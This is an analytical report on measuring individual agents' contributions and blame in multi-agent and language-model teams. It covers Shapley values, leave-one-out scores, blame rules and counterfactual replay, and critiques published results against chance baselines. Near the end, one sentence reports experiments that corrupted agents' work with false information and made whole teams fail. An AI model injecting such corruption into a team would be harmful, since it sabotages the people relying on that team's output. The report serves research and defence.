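Sampling lets an analyst estimate the Shapley value without measuring every coalition. The analyst draws a random joining order, measures the outcome after each agent joins, and records each increase. An agent's average increase over many orders is an estimate of its score. For twenty agents, 1,000 orders require measuring at most about 20,000 coalitions instead of 1,048,576. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For A, who adds 12 in two thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, the typical error is about 0.57 after 100 orders and 0.06 after 10,000.

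Like exact scores, the estimates always add up to the right total, even when individual estimates are badly wrong, so the sum can't be used to check their accuracy.

An analyst can also sample coalitions directly, and compare the outcome with and without one agent. The sampling probabilities then decide which rule the average estimates. If every coalition is equally likely, the result approaches the Banzhaf value. To estimate the Shapley value, the analyst has to draw a size first, with each size equally likely, and then draw the members. (For populations in which no single agent matters much, there is a continuous version called the Aumann–Shapley value.)

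### What an absent agent does

An analyst can leave an agent out of a theoretical game, but in a running team the absent agent's body may still be present and other agents may still wait for its messages, so the analyst has to decide what it does. In an early test of Shapley values on teams trained by reinforcement learning, Heuillet and colleagues compared replacing the absent agent with one that does nothing, one that acts randomly and one that copies another agent. Weinberg instead has absent agents follow a fixed baseline policy.

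Heuillet and colleagues used two games. In the first, three predators chase a faster prey. Even when all the predators had the same speed, they contributed unequally, and their scores ranked them in the same order as their number of catches over 10,000 episodes. When the researchers set the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, faster predators received higher scores. These results are encouraging, but agreement with catches is a limited test, because the Shapley value is used partly to credit predators that help without making the catch, such as one that drives the prey towards another predator.

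Each agent's score was estimated by sampling coalitions and running one episode with the agent and one without it for each sample. With 1,000 samples per agent, the estimates differed from the exact scores by 5% on average when the predators were equally fast. When their speeds differed, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose score was close to zero. Sampling saved little in such a small team, taking 6,000 episodes compared with 8,000 for running all eight coalitions 1,000 times each. In the second game, 1,000 samples for each of five agents took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

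That game, Harvest, offers better evidence. Six agents collect apples, but a tree that loses all its apples stops producing new ones. Five agents had similar scores and the sixth had a score near zero. The researchers saw the sixth wander around without picking apples and sometimes hit the edge of the map. When they removed it from the game, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as its score had predicted.

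The choice of stand-in made a large difference in Harvest. Scores with idle stand-ins differed from scores with copied actions by an average of 73.1 units of reward, almost one sixth of what the whole team earned. Scores with random and copied actions differed by only 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues prefer idle stand-ins because moving ones can hit the border or destroy trees, which they say lowers the scores.

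By the efficiency axiom, exact Shapley values sum to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of stand-ins. Any damage the stand-ins do lowers the second reward and so raises the sum. Switching from idle to randomly moving stand-ins can therefore lower the sum only if the moving ones earn more, for example by picking some apples by accident. The choice of stand-in is better understood as a choice of comparison. Replacing an agent with an idle stand-in measures the value of having that agent at all, while replacing it with a random one measures the value of its trained behaviour. Idle stand-ins can also do damage, as when a stopped robot blocks a corridor.

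Because Heuillet and colleagues average over many episodes, their scores describe a trained team in general and don't show who was responsible for one result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this by building the value function from a single run of a language-model team. The method traces each valuable part of the output back to the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to support it. A coalition gets credit for that part if it includes at least one such set. On the day when B warned A of a patrol while C watched an empty street, the only such set would be {A, B}, and the Shapley values would be 6, 6 and 0. This fits that day's events better than 8, 2 and 2, but it gives C no credit for being available as a backup.

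There is also a cheaper way to score a running team. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, calculate a leave-one-out score at every time step and average the results over T steps:

Importanceᵢ = (1 / T) × Σ ( rₜ − rₜ without i )

Here rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and "without i" means that agent i does nothing for that one step. Most simulators can't undo a step, so the method copies the simulator for each agent and runs the alternative step in that copy. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

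They report a strong correlation with exact Shapley values in a foraging game and a warehouse game. However, the method can miss agents that back each other up, just as leave-one-out scores miss the lookouts. It also counts only immediate rewards. Robots in the warehouse game earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf, so a robot that pauses halfway through a delivery loses no reward at that step.

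### Learning which agents a team can spare

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces EMAI, a method that scores every agent at every time step. EMAI trains a "masking agent" for each team member while the team's own behaviour stays fixed. At each step, the masking agent either lets its team member act normally or replaces that member's action with a random one.

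The masking agents learn to keep the team's expected reward close to its normal level, estimated from 500 ordinary episodes. They also get a small bonus for every action they randomise. This teaches them to randomise only the agents that the team can spare at that moment. An agent counts as important if its masking agent is unlikely to randomise it. The masking agents train together, with a central network that estimates the value of their joint choices, because the effect of one random action can depend on the other agents and may only appear several steps later.

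The researchers tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At each step they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI ranked as most important and measured how much the team's reward changed. They divided this by the change after randomising the action of an agent picked by chance, so a ratio of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. EMAI's ratios ranged from 1.22 in one football scenario to 4.34 in one StarCraft battle, and were 11% to 118% higher than those of three other methods. In the largest battle, with 27 agents on the team, two of the other methods did worse than chance.

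This test favours EMAI, because it changes the team in the same way as EMAI's training does. In a more independent experiment, the researchers replaced the top-ranked agent's action with one recorded in a similar situation during a successful episode. The average reward rose in all seven tasks, and by more than with the other methods. In a football counter-attack it rose by 1.44, compared with 0.07 for the next best method. In one of the navigation tasks, though, the standard deviation (1.11) was larger than the gain (0.72).

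EMAI's scores are probabilities, so they rank agents but don't divide the reward between them. EMAI may also score equal agents differently. In the courier team, the masking agents could safely randomise one lookout but not both. If the bonus is small compared with the 12 at stake, their best strategy is to always randomise the same lookout. B might then look useless and C as important as A, even though B and C, the two lookouts, are interchangeable.

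### From contribution to blame

Suppose A works but both lookouts, B and C, sleep, and the team earns nothing. Every coalition of these agents, behaving as they did, earns 0, so each agent's contribution score is 0. Yet B and C deserve more blame than A, because either of them could have prevented the failure by staying awake.

Blame therefore needs a different comparison. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares what a team achieved with the best it could have achieved, and calls the difference the team's inefficiency, Δ. For each set of agents S, it also calculates Δ_S, the most that S could have added by behaving differently while everyone else behaved as before. An analyst can then use Δ_S as the value function. In the example, Δ is 12, and the Shapley value gives B and C 6 each and A nothing.

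The simplest alternative is to blame each agent for how much it alone could have improved the outcome, which the paper calls marginal contribution. This gives B and C 12 each, so the blame totals 24 for a loss of 12. If A had been asleep as well, no agent could have fixed the problem alone, so this method would blame nobody. The Shapley value would then give A 8, B 2 and C 2.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five rules for assigning blame on seven conditions. Two of the rules are less familiar. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have recovered. Average participation takes what each set of agents could have recovered, splits it equally among the members who can make a difference in at least one set, and averages the shares over all sets.

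| Condition | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame is no more than the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |
| Rationality: no group gets more blame than it could have recovered | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symmetry: equal agents get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
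| Invariance: an agent who could never have helped gets none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on what the agent could add to each set, and never falls when those amounts rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that improves the result | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |

The economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. His result partly addresses the criticism of additivity, because it doesn't use that axiom.

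No rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity at once. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with an example in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one agent chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Every other combination earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose 0, so the loss is 2. Either agent could have avoided this loss alone by choosing 2, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent switches to 1, the team's reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The reward is now 0.9 whatever the second agent chooses, so by invariance that agent gets no blame. By efficiency the first agent gets all 1.1, which is more blame than before even though its switch reduced the loss.

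This is a serious problem if agents learn from the scores or their developers pay penalties based on them, because the Shapley value can then discourage improvements. It matters less in a report that only has to account for the whole loss. Average participation is a compromise that never assigns more blame than the total loss, but it usually leaves part of the loss unassigned.

The conflict also appeared in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned with a model of the first, whose accuracy the researchers varied. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent got the least blame when its model was correct and it was acting as well as it could. This was not the case under the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

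An investigator often has to estimate how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty in these estimates should never increase an agent's blame. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Their method assigns the lowest blame consistent with what the investigator knows. As uncertainty grows, it leaves more of the loss unassigned, which can weaken the incentive to behave well.

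All of these rules judge agents by results. In an example from the same paper, one driver ignores a stop sign and hits another who is driving within the speed limit. The first driver could not have avoided the crash, but the second probably would have avoided it by speeding. A rule based on results therefore gives more blame to the second driver, who obeyed the law. Finding out who broke the law requires a separate check.

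The blame scores above are also averages over many possible runs. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) analyses single events by looking for the smallest sets of actions that would have changed the outcome. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's established measure of responsibility divides the number of an agent's actions in such a set by the total number of actions that would have to change. On a normal day, the courier team would have failed without A's work, so A's responsibility for the success is 1. The team would also have failed if both lookouts had stopped working, but not if only one had, so each lookout has a responsibility of 1/2. These numbers sum to 2, so they aren't shares of the outcome.

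How an outcome is divided depends on what counts as a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. An influential definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine, even though the assassin would have switched to the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues offer a definition that leaves the bodyguard out, since changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, correcting for such problems changed the agents' responsibility scores, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The number of combinations of actions to check grows quickly with the length of a run. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution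 in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes without checking every combination.

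## How do scores for single actions become an account of who, when and what?

Scores for single actions are more precise than scores for whole agents, but there are far more of them. Ten agents that each act 34 times produce 340 scores, and a reader can't tell from a list that long who caused a crash or when it began. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the scores by agent to find who drove an event, by time step to find when it began, and by type of behaviour to find what the agents did to bring it about.

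### Every action as a player

Tang and colleagues study simulations in which language-model agents run an economy, trade in a market or react to posts on a social network. Each simulation has a risk measure, such as price volatility. An extreme event happens when this measure first exceeds a threshold that experts chose, and the group outcome is the risk at that moment.

The Shapley calculation treats each action as a separate player, so an agent's choices at steps 3 and 4 are two different players. To find the value of a coalition, the researchers rerun the simulation, keeping the actions in the coalition and replacing every other action with a safe one chosen by experts. Prices or opinions then develop by the simulation's usual rules. The coalition's value is the final risk in this rerun minus the final risk when every action is the safe one. The scores therefore add up to the difference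 in final risk between the original run and an entirely safe run.

The researchers estimate the scores from 1,000 random orders, starting each time from the safe run and restoring the original actions one by one. A typical run of the economy has 338 actions, so scoring them takes about 338,000 reruns, but the reruns don't require new decisions from a language model. In small versions of the economy and the market, with four agents and five steps, the sampled scores had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the exact ones, where 1 means identical proportions. The full simulations have at least thirteen times as many actions, so their estimates may be less accurate.

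Replaying recorded actions also prevents the agents from reacting. If one trader's panic sale is removed from a rerun, the traders who sold in response still sell, so the score for the panic sale leaves out the sales it triggered. Such reactions can be a large part of an action's effect. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated an AI and a clinician who together failed to treat a patient with sepsis. A different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect came from what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards, and the rest came from the change in the patient's condition.

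*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws one decision from the same language model, lets the run continue from there many times, and reports how often it ends badly, with a confidence interval. This includes reactions to the new decision, but it makes timing harder to read. Suppose a run has three steps and fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens half the time. In a failed run, redrawing step 2 prevents the failure half the time. Redrawing step 1 does too, because the agent then has to take step 2 again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, here step 2, rather than the step with the largest effect.

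The two methods also use different baselines. If an agent makes the same dangerous choice every time, redrawing the choice changes nothing and the agent's score is zero. Replacing the choice with a safe one can give the same agent a high score. The safe baseline seems more useful to an operator who wants to know which behaviour to restrict.

### When the totals tell different stories

Suppose three agents trade one share over four steps. P always buys, while Q and R always sell. The price becomes so volatile that the risk reaches 10, above a threshold of 9, whereas it would have stayed at 0 if everyone had held. The actions have these scores:

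| Trader | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (buys) | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1 | 8 |
| Q (sells) | −2 | −1 | −2 | +6 | 1 |
| R (sells) | −1 | −2 | −1 | +5 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

P's row accounts for 80% of the total risk, and the column for step 4 accounts for all of it. Grouped by behaviour, the scores total 8 for buying and 2 for selling. P's purchase at step 4 was the only purchase that lowered the risk, but a reader who combines these totals will conclude that P caused the event by making it.

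P's early purchases raised the risk, and Q and R's early sales offset them. At step 4, Q and R's sales raised the risk sharply. All three sets of totals are correct, but each hides scores that cancel out. To avoid the wrong conclusion, an analyst could break down each agent's total by time step, or at least add up positive and negative scores separately.

An agent's total can also differ from the score it would get as a single player. If one agent did both lookouts' jobs in the courier team, it would score 6 as a single player, but its total would be only 4 if the two jobs counted as separate actions. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces such gaps to interactions between members of a group and players outside it. In the courier team, the interaction among all three players is −12. The lookouts receive −8 of this as two players, but only −6 if they count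 as one.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that adding up the scores of a group's inputs gives the same result as scoring the group as one player if the groups are independent and the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group. Agents that trade at a common price are unlikely to meet the equivalent conditions. When deciding whether to remove a whole agent, it is therefore better to score the agent as one player than to add up the scores of its actions.

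### Five summary measures

Tang and colleagues reduce the totals further, to five numbers for each run. *Risk latency* describes how early the risk built up. Add the step totals in order, and let T* be the first step at which the running total passes 90% of the threshold. If the event happens at step T, then

latency = (T − T*) / T

If every step adds the same amount, the latency is about 0.1. For the three traders, the running total stays at 0 until step 4, so the latency is 0, even though P's purchases add to the risk from step 1.

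*Concentration among agents* is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, applied to the sizes of the agents' totals. If φᵢ is the total of agent i and N is the number of agents,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |φᵢ| − |φⱼ| | / (2N × Σᵢ |φᵢ|)

G is 0 when all agents have equal totals. If k agents share the risk equally and the others contribute nothing, G is 1 − k/N. The traders' totals of 8, 1 and 1 give a G of 0.47. The formula ignores signs, so an agent that lowered the risk counts as much as one that raised it by the same amount.

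*Correlation with instability* compares the size of each agent's total with the standard deviation of its scores over time. A high value means the agents with the largest totals also had the most variable scores. Among the traders, the correlation is −0.94 because P has by far the largest total and the steadiest scores.

*Synchronisation* measures whether the agents push the risk in the same direction at the same time. For each step, divide the absolute value of the step total by the sum of the absolute scores, then average over the steps:

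Z = average over t of |Σᵢ φᵢₜ| / Σᵢ |φᵢₜ|

The traders cancel each other out completely in the first three steps and score 10/12 in the last, so Z is 0.21.

*Concentration among behaviours* is the Gini coefficient of the totals for each type of behaviour. With totals of 8 for buying and 2 for selling, it is 0.3.

### The simulations and the deletion test

Tang and colleagues applied the method to three existing types of simulation:

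| | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average number of steps | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20.6 |
| Risk measure | Volatility of inflation | Volatility of a market index | Variance of opinions |
| Safe action | Work, and consume at a rate of 0.8 | Hold | Neither post nor react |
| Types of behaviour | 8 combinations of working and consuming | Trades in 10 sector indices | 6 combinations of posting and reacting |

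They used GPT-4o mini (GPT-4o is listed for some social network results), Llama-3.1-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each model in each simulation, they collected five runs that ended in an extreme event, 75 in all.

To test the scores, the researchers replaced the 3 or 10 highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the final risk fell. They compared the Shapley scores with random scores, two methods that ask a language model to rate the actions, and a method they label Agent Tracer. The original Agent Tracer is a trained model, but according to their appendix, they used leave-one-out scores for single actions instead.

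The Shapley scores did best in 24 of the 30 comparisons. In the market with GPT-4o mini, for example, replacing the ten actions with the highest Shapley scores cut the risk by 60%, compared with 22% for leave-one-out and about 5% for the two language-model ratings. The ratings often did no better than random scores in the market and the social network. The comparison puts the ratings at a slight disadvantage, since their prompts don't specify which safe action will replace each original one.

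Leave-one-out won the other six comparisons:

| Simulation and model | Actions replaced | Fall in risk, Shapley | Fall in risk, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 17.0% | 44.9% |
| Market, Qwen-Plus | 3 | 52.8% | 65.1% |
| Social network, GPT-4o mini | 3 | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Social network, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| Social network, Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
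| Social network, Qwen-Plus | 3 | 4.6% | 7.4% |

Five of these six involve only three replacements. This makes sense, because a leave-one-out score measures the effect of changing one action while everything else stays the same. The Shapley value averages over many situations further from the real run, which should help more when many actions change at once. Leave-one-out also takes about a thousand times less computation here.

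A later paper from the same laboratory, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), found almost no difference between sampled Shapley values and leave-one-out scores for ranking whole agents. In its version of the economy, replacing the actions of the five top-ranked agents lowered the risk by 77.1% with Shapley rankings and 76.1% with leave-one-out rankings, compared with 40% with random rankings.

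The deletion results of Tang and colleagues call for caution for two reasons. First, the market results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku with three actions replaced are identical to two decimal places under all five methods, which looks like a copying error. Second, the safe action doesn't seem to be safe in every context. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing three random actions raised the risk by 86%, and replacing the three with the highest Shapley scores raised it by 32%. This is probably because the risk measure responds to sudden changes in inflation, which an agent can cause by changing its behaviour for a single step.

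It isn't obvious what a neutral action in an economy would be. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses a baseline agent that doesn't work, consume or invest during the step in question, which is almost the opposite of working and consuming at a rate of 0.8. That paper also uses a different risk measure, so we can't tell from its results how much the choice of baseline matters by itself.

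### What chance alone would produce

Tang and colleagues conclude that a few agents usually drive extreme events, that these agents tend to be unstable, that agents raise or lower risk together, and that a few behaviours account for most of the risk. Their evidence is that concentration among agents is often above 0.4, the correlation with instability above 0.6, synchronisation above 0.3 and concentration among behaviours above 0.5. But even random scores produce values well above zero for three of these measures. The chance values below are this report's own calculation.

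Suppose the agents' totals are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average absolute value of a draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80 (SciPy, *HalfNormal Distribution*). For two draws x and y, the larger absolute value is (|x + y| + |x − y|) / 2. Both x + y and x − y have a standard deviation of √2, so the larger absolute value averages √2 × 0.80 = 1.13. The average gap between the two absolute values is therefore 2 × 1.13 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.66.

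The Gini coefficient is this average gap divided by twice the mean. *Two more ways of spelling Gini Coefficient with Applications* (2022) credits this relationship to Corrado Gini in 1914. Here the coefficient is 0.66 / 1.60, or about 0.41 (exactly √2 − 1). In a small group of N agents, this value is multiplied by roughly (N − 1)/N because the formula also compares each agent with itself. This gives about 0.37 for 10 agents and 0.39 for 20.

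For synchronisation, suppose the scores within each step are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The sum of N scores then has a standard deviation of √N, so its absolute value averages √N × 0.80. The sum of the absolute scores averages N × 0.80. Dividing the first average by the second gives a Z of about 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 agents and 0.22 for 20. The chance value of the correlation with instability is 0, because the mean and standard deviation of a normal sample are independent.

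The table gives the lowest and highest of the five models' averages, with the chance value in brackets:

| Measure | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration among agents | 0.46 to 0.61 (0.37) | 0.43 to 0.51 (0.37) | 0.33 to 0.40 (0.39) |
| Correlation with instability | 0.68 to 0.85 (0) | 0.51 to 0.81 (0) | −0.13 to 0.65 (0) |
| Synchronisation | 0.37 to 0.60 (0.32) | 0.25 to 0.35 (0.32) | 0.42 to 0.73 (0.22) |
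| Concentration among behaviours | 0.51 to 0.74 (0.36) | 0.57 to 0.75 (0.37) | 0.62 to 0.65 (0.35) |

Concentration among agents is clearly above chance in the economy. By chance alone, an average over five runs with ten agents would typically vary by about 0.03, and even the lowest value in the economy is 0.09 above the chance value. In the market all five models are above chance, but some only slightly. In the social network none is clearly above it, so those runs don't support the claim that a few agents drive events. (On a real social platform with more than a million users, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* attributes most of the outcome to the many ordinary users.)

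Even where risk is more concentrated than chance would produce, attributing it to "a few agents" can exaggerate the concentration. The median coefficient in the market, 0.44, is what a group of ten would have if five or six agents shared the risk equally and the rest contributed nothing. The highest coefficient in the economy, 0.61, corresponds to about four agents out of ten.

Synchronisation is above chance in the economy and the social network but not in the market, where three of the five models are below 0.32. Tang and colleagues mention a cutoff of 0.3, which is below the chance value for ten agents. Concentration among behaviours is well above chance everywhere.

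The natural baseline for latency is 0.1, the value it would have if every step contributed equally. The economy's latencies of 0.46 to 0.79 are far above this, which fits the claim that risk built up early and stayed hidden, although a running total that swings widely can also pass 90% early and then fall back. Three of the five market latencies are below 0.05, or about one step before the event, and the other two are 0.14 and 0.22.

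The social network's latencies are almost exactly zero, which may be partly due to the definitions. In the all-safe run nobody posts or reacts, so opinions keep their initial variance, and the scores add up only to the increase above that. If the 90% threshold applies to the full variance, the running total might pass it only at the very end, or never, even if opinions moved apart gradually.

### What the yardstick leaves out

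The chance values assume that scores average zero, but all 75 runs ended in an extreme event, so their scores must add up to a substantial positive number. This raises synchronisation even if the agents act independently. If independent scores average half a standard deviation above zero, Z is about 0.56 for 20 agents, which is higher than four of the five values in the social network. So those values are weak evidence that the agents moved together.

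The calculation also assumes that all agents have scores of similar size. If one agent trades ten times as much as another, its total and standard deviation will both tend to be about ten times as large. The two also rise together when an agent's total comes almost entirely from a single action. Either would produce a strong correlation with instability, so the high correlations in the economy and the market don't show that erratic agents are more dangerous than steady agents of the same size.

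If the totals had more extreme values than a normal distribution gives, the concentration expected by chance would be higher. If their absolute values follow an exponential distribution, the Gini coefficient for ten agents averages 0.45. Three of the five market values are below 0.45, but all five values in the economy are still above it.

Concentration among behaviours has a similar problem because some behaviours are more common than others. If every action had the same score, the measure would only show how unevenly the agents used the available behaviours. A common behaviour with small scores can also have a larger total than a rare one that is dangerous every time. Giving the average score per action alongside the total would show whether a total is large because the behaviour is common or because each action scores highly.

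Calm runs of the same simulations would be a better comparison than any formula. Tang and colleagues selected only runs with extreme events, so even their clearest results could describe how these agents always behave. If the ten agents in the economy are just as unequal in calm runs, their inequality doesn't explain why some runs end in a crisis.

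## How much do the removal method, the weighting and the metric decide which agent looks important?

The choice of stand-in changed the scores in the apple-collecting game Harvest, and the weighting changed them for the courier team. Lu and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in teams of language-model agents by varying the intervention (what the analyst does to an agent), the weighting of coalitions and the metric.

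### Scoring a change to the team

Let S be the set of agents that the analyst has changed, and let ν(S) be the team's average result when those agents are changed and the rest work normally. The score of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(S) × ( ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the weights w come from a rule such as Shapley or leave-one-out.

A positive score means that intervening on the agent raises the outcome, so removal scores have the opposite sign from usual. In the courier team, A's leave-one-out score becomes −12 and its Shapley value −8, because removing A lowers the earnings. The agent at the top of a removal ranking is therefore the one whose removal helps the team most, or harms it least. This explains why, when Lu and colleagues removed the top-ranked agent from teams doing office tasks, the success rate rose by 3.5 percentage points and the teams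 used 26.5% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

They compared four interventions:

| Intervention | What the analyst does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Runs the team without the agent | Whether the team can do without the agent |
| Imagined removal | Asks a model to predict the result without the agent | What a model believes about the agent's absence |
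| Model replacement | Gives the agent a different language model, with the same role, prompt and tools | Whether the role needs this particular model |
| Prompt improvement | Gives the agent a better prompt | How much the agent could still improve |

Model replacement extends an idea from *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), which scored the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of single agents.

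Each team had one of four structures. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate and the first successful attempt counts. In a decentralised team, they share their findings with each other between rounds. In a centralised team, an extra agent called the orchestrator hands out subtasks, reads the results and writes the final answer, and the workers can't talk to each other. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can talk to each other.

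Lu and colleagues tested each structure on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft, WorkBench has office tasks such as scheduling meetings, BrowseComp-Plus has difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems. The teams had four or five workers, all running on GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated the scores from 100 tasks per benchmark and used 200 other tasks to test changes based on those scores.

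### Imagining an agent's absence

Imagined removal is much cheaper than real removal. On PlanCraft, computing Shapley values for all four team structures cost about $705 with real removal and about $27 with imagined removal.

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, which studies groups of models that debate a question over several rounds. At the end of a debate, they asked all but one of the agents to rethink the question while disregarding the remaining agent's responses, instead of repeating the debate without that agent. They tested this on three sets of questions with groups of three to five agents, leaving out either a strong or a weak agent. In 14 of the 18 comparisons, the group's accuracy moved in the same direction as in a real debate without that agent.

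Lu and colleagues used a different version, in which a separate model reads the transcripts and predicts whether the remaining agents would have succeeded. On PlanCraft, its predictions disagreed with real execution in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed.

The model was often better at ranking coalitions than at estimating their success rates. In centralised teams, the rank correlation between predicted and real results was 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. This is good, since two sets of real runs had a correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86. But R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for predictions worse than always guessing the average, was between −12 and −39. In hybrid teams, the model couldn't rank the coalitions either, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.14.

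GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did, so using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues also tried giving the model a detailed rubric, having it revise its first answer, and taking a majority vote of three answers, but none of these helped consistently.

The predictions were most accurate for independent teams on LiveCodeBench, with R² between 0.79 and 0.96. Only the Coder can write the solution there, so a team without it fails. When the agents shared their work, the model predicted a much higher chance of success for teams without a Coder. This is probably because the other agents' messages still contain what they learned from the Coder, so ignoring the Coder's own messages doesn't remove its influence. This may be less of a problem in a debate, where every agent has its own answer.

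Language models may be more useful for comparing real runs than for simulating runs that never happened. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) runs several versions of a team, each with different prompts, on the same question. A language model then compares the runs and gives each agent a credit between −1 and 1. The credits don't have to add up to the team's score. Teams whose prompts were tuned with these credits solved 42% of the tasks in a programming benchmark, compared with 23% for the best rival method. On school mathematics the figures were 82% and 70%, but on questions that require combining several documents, a rival did slightly better. These results show that the credits are useful for improving prompts, but they aren't a direct test of whether each credit matches the agent's real effect.

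### Removing an agent or replacing its model

Real removal and model replacement also give different answers. To measure how concentrated the scores are, Lu and colleagues use normalised entropy. If pᵢ is the size of agent i's score, ignoring its sign, divided by the total size of all n scores, then

H = −( Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ) / log n

H is 1 if all the scores have the same size and 0 if only one agent has a nonzero score. For the courier team, the Shapley values of 8, 2 and 2 give 0.79, while the leave-one-out scores of 12, 0 and 0 give 0. In centralised teams, the entropies were:

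| Benchmark | Shapley, removal | Shapley, replacement | Leave-one-out, removal | Leave-one-out, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.387 |
| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.678 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.984 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.524 | 0.815 |

With Shapley values, removal concentrates importance on fewer agents than replacement does in all four benchmarks, mainly because of the orchestrator. The orchestrator has the most negative removal score in every centralised and hybrid team, ranging from −0.16 to −0.34, which means that removing it lowers the success rate by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, changes the success rate by only −4 to +3 points, so these teams need an orchestrator, but a different model can do the job about as well.

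With leave-one-out scores, the pattern reverses on PlanCraft and WorkBench. Chance may explain some of this. Most replacement scores are tiny, and because entropy ignores their size, chance can make them look concentrated or spread out. Half of the Shapley values for replacement are at most about one percentage point in size. A success rate of 40% over 300 independent runs has a standard error of almost 3 points, and a leave-one-out score is the difference between two such rates, though using the same tasks for both reduces the error somewhat. It is safer to conclude that replacing the model made little difference for most agents than that importance was spread evenly among them.

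Measuring importance by the gain from a better prompt picks out different agents again. In independent and decentralised teams on LiveCodeBench, removing the Coder lowers the score by more than 60 points, but giving it a better prompt raises the score by only 2 or 3. The Coder's removal score is high because only the Coder can use the editing tool, and a new prompt doesn't change that. Some of the largest gains came from improving the prompts of the analytics and calendar agents on WorkBench.

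Replacement scores also depend on the substitute model. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes in PlanCraft teams that normally ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and the agent rankings differed, especially in the lower ranks. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

An analyst worried about attacks would need another intervention. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports experiments that inserted false information into agents' work. Some agents that contributed little content could still make the whole team fail when corrupted, because other agents depended on their decisions.

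### How much the weighting matters

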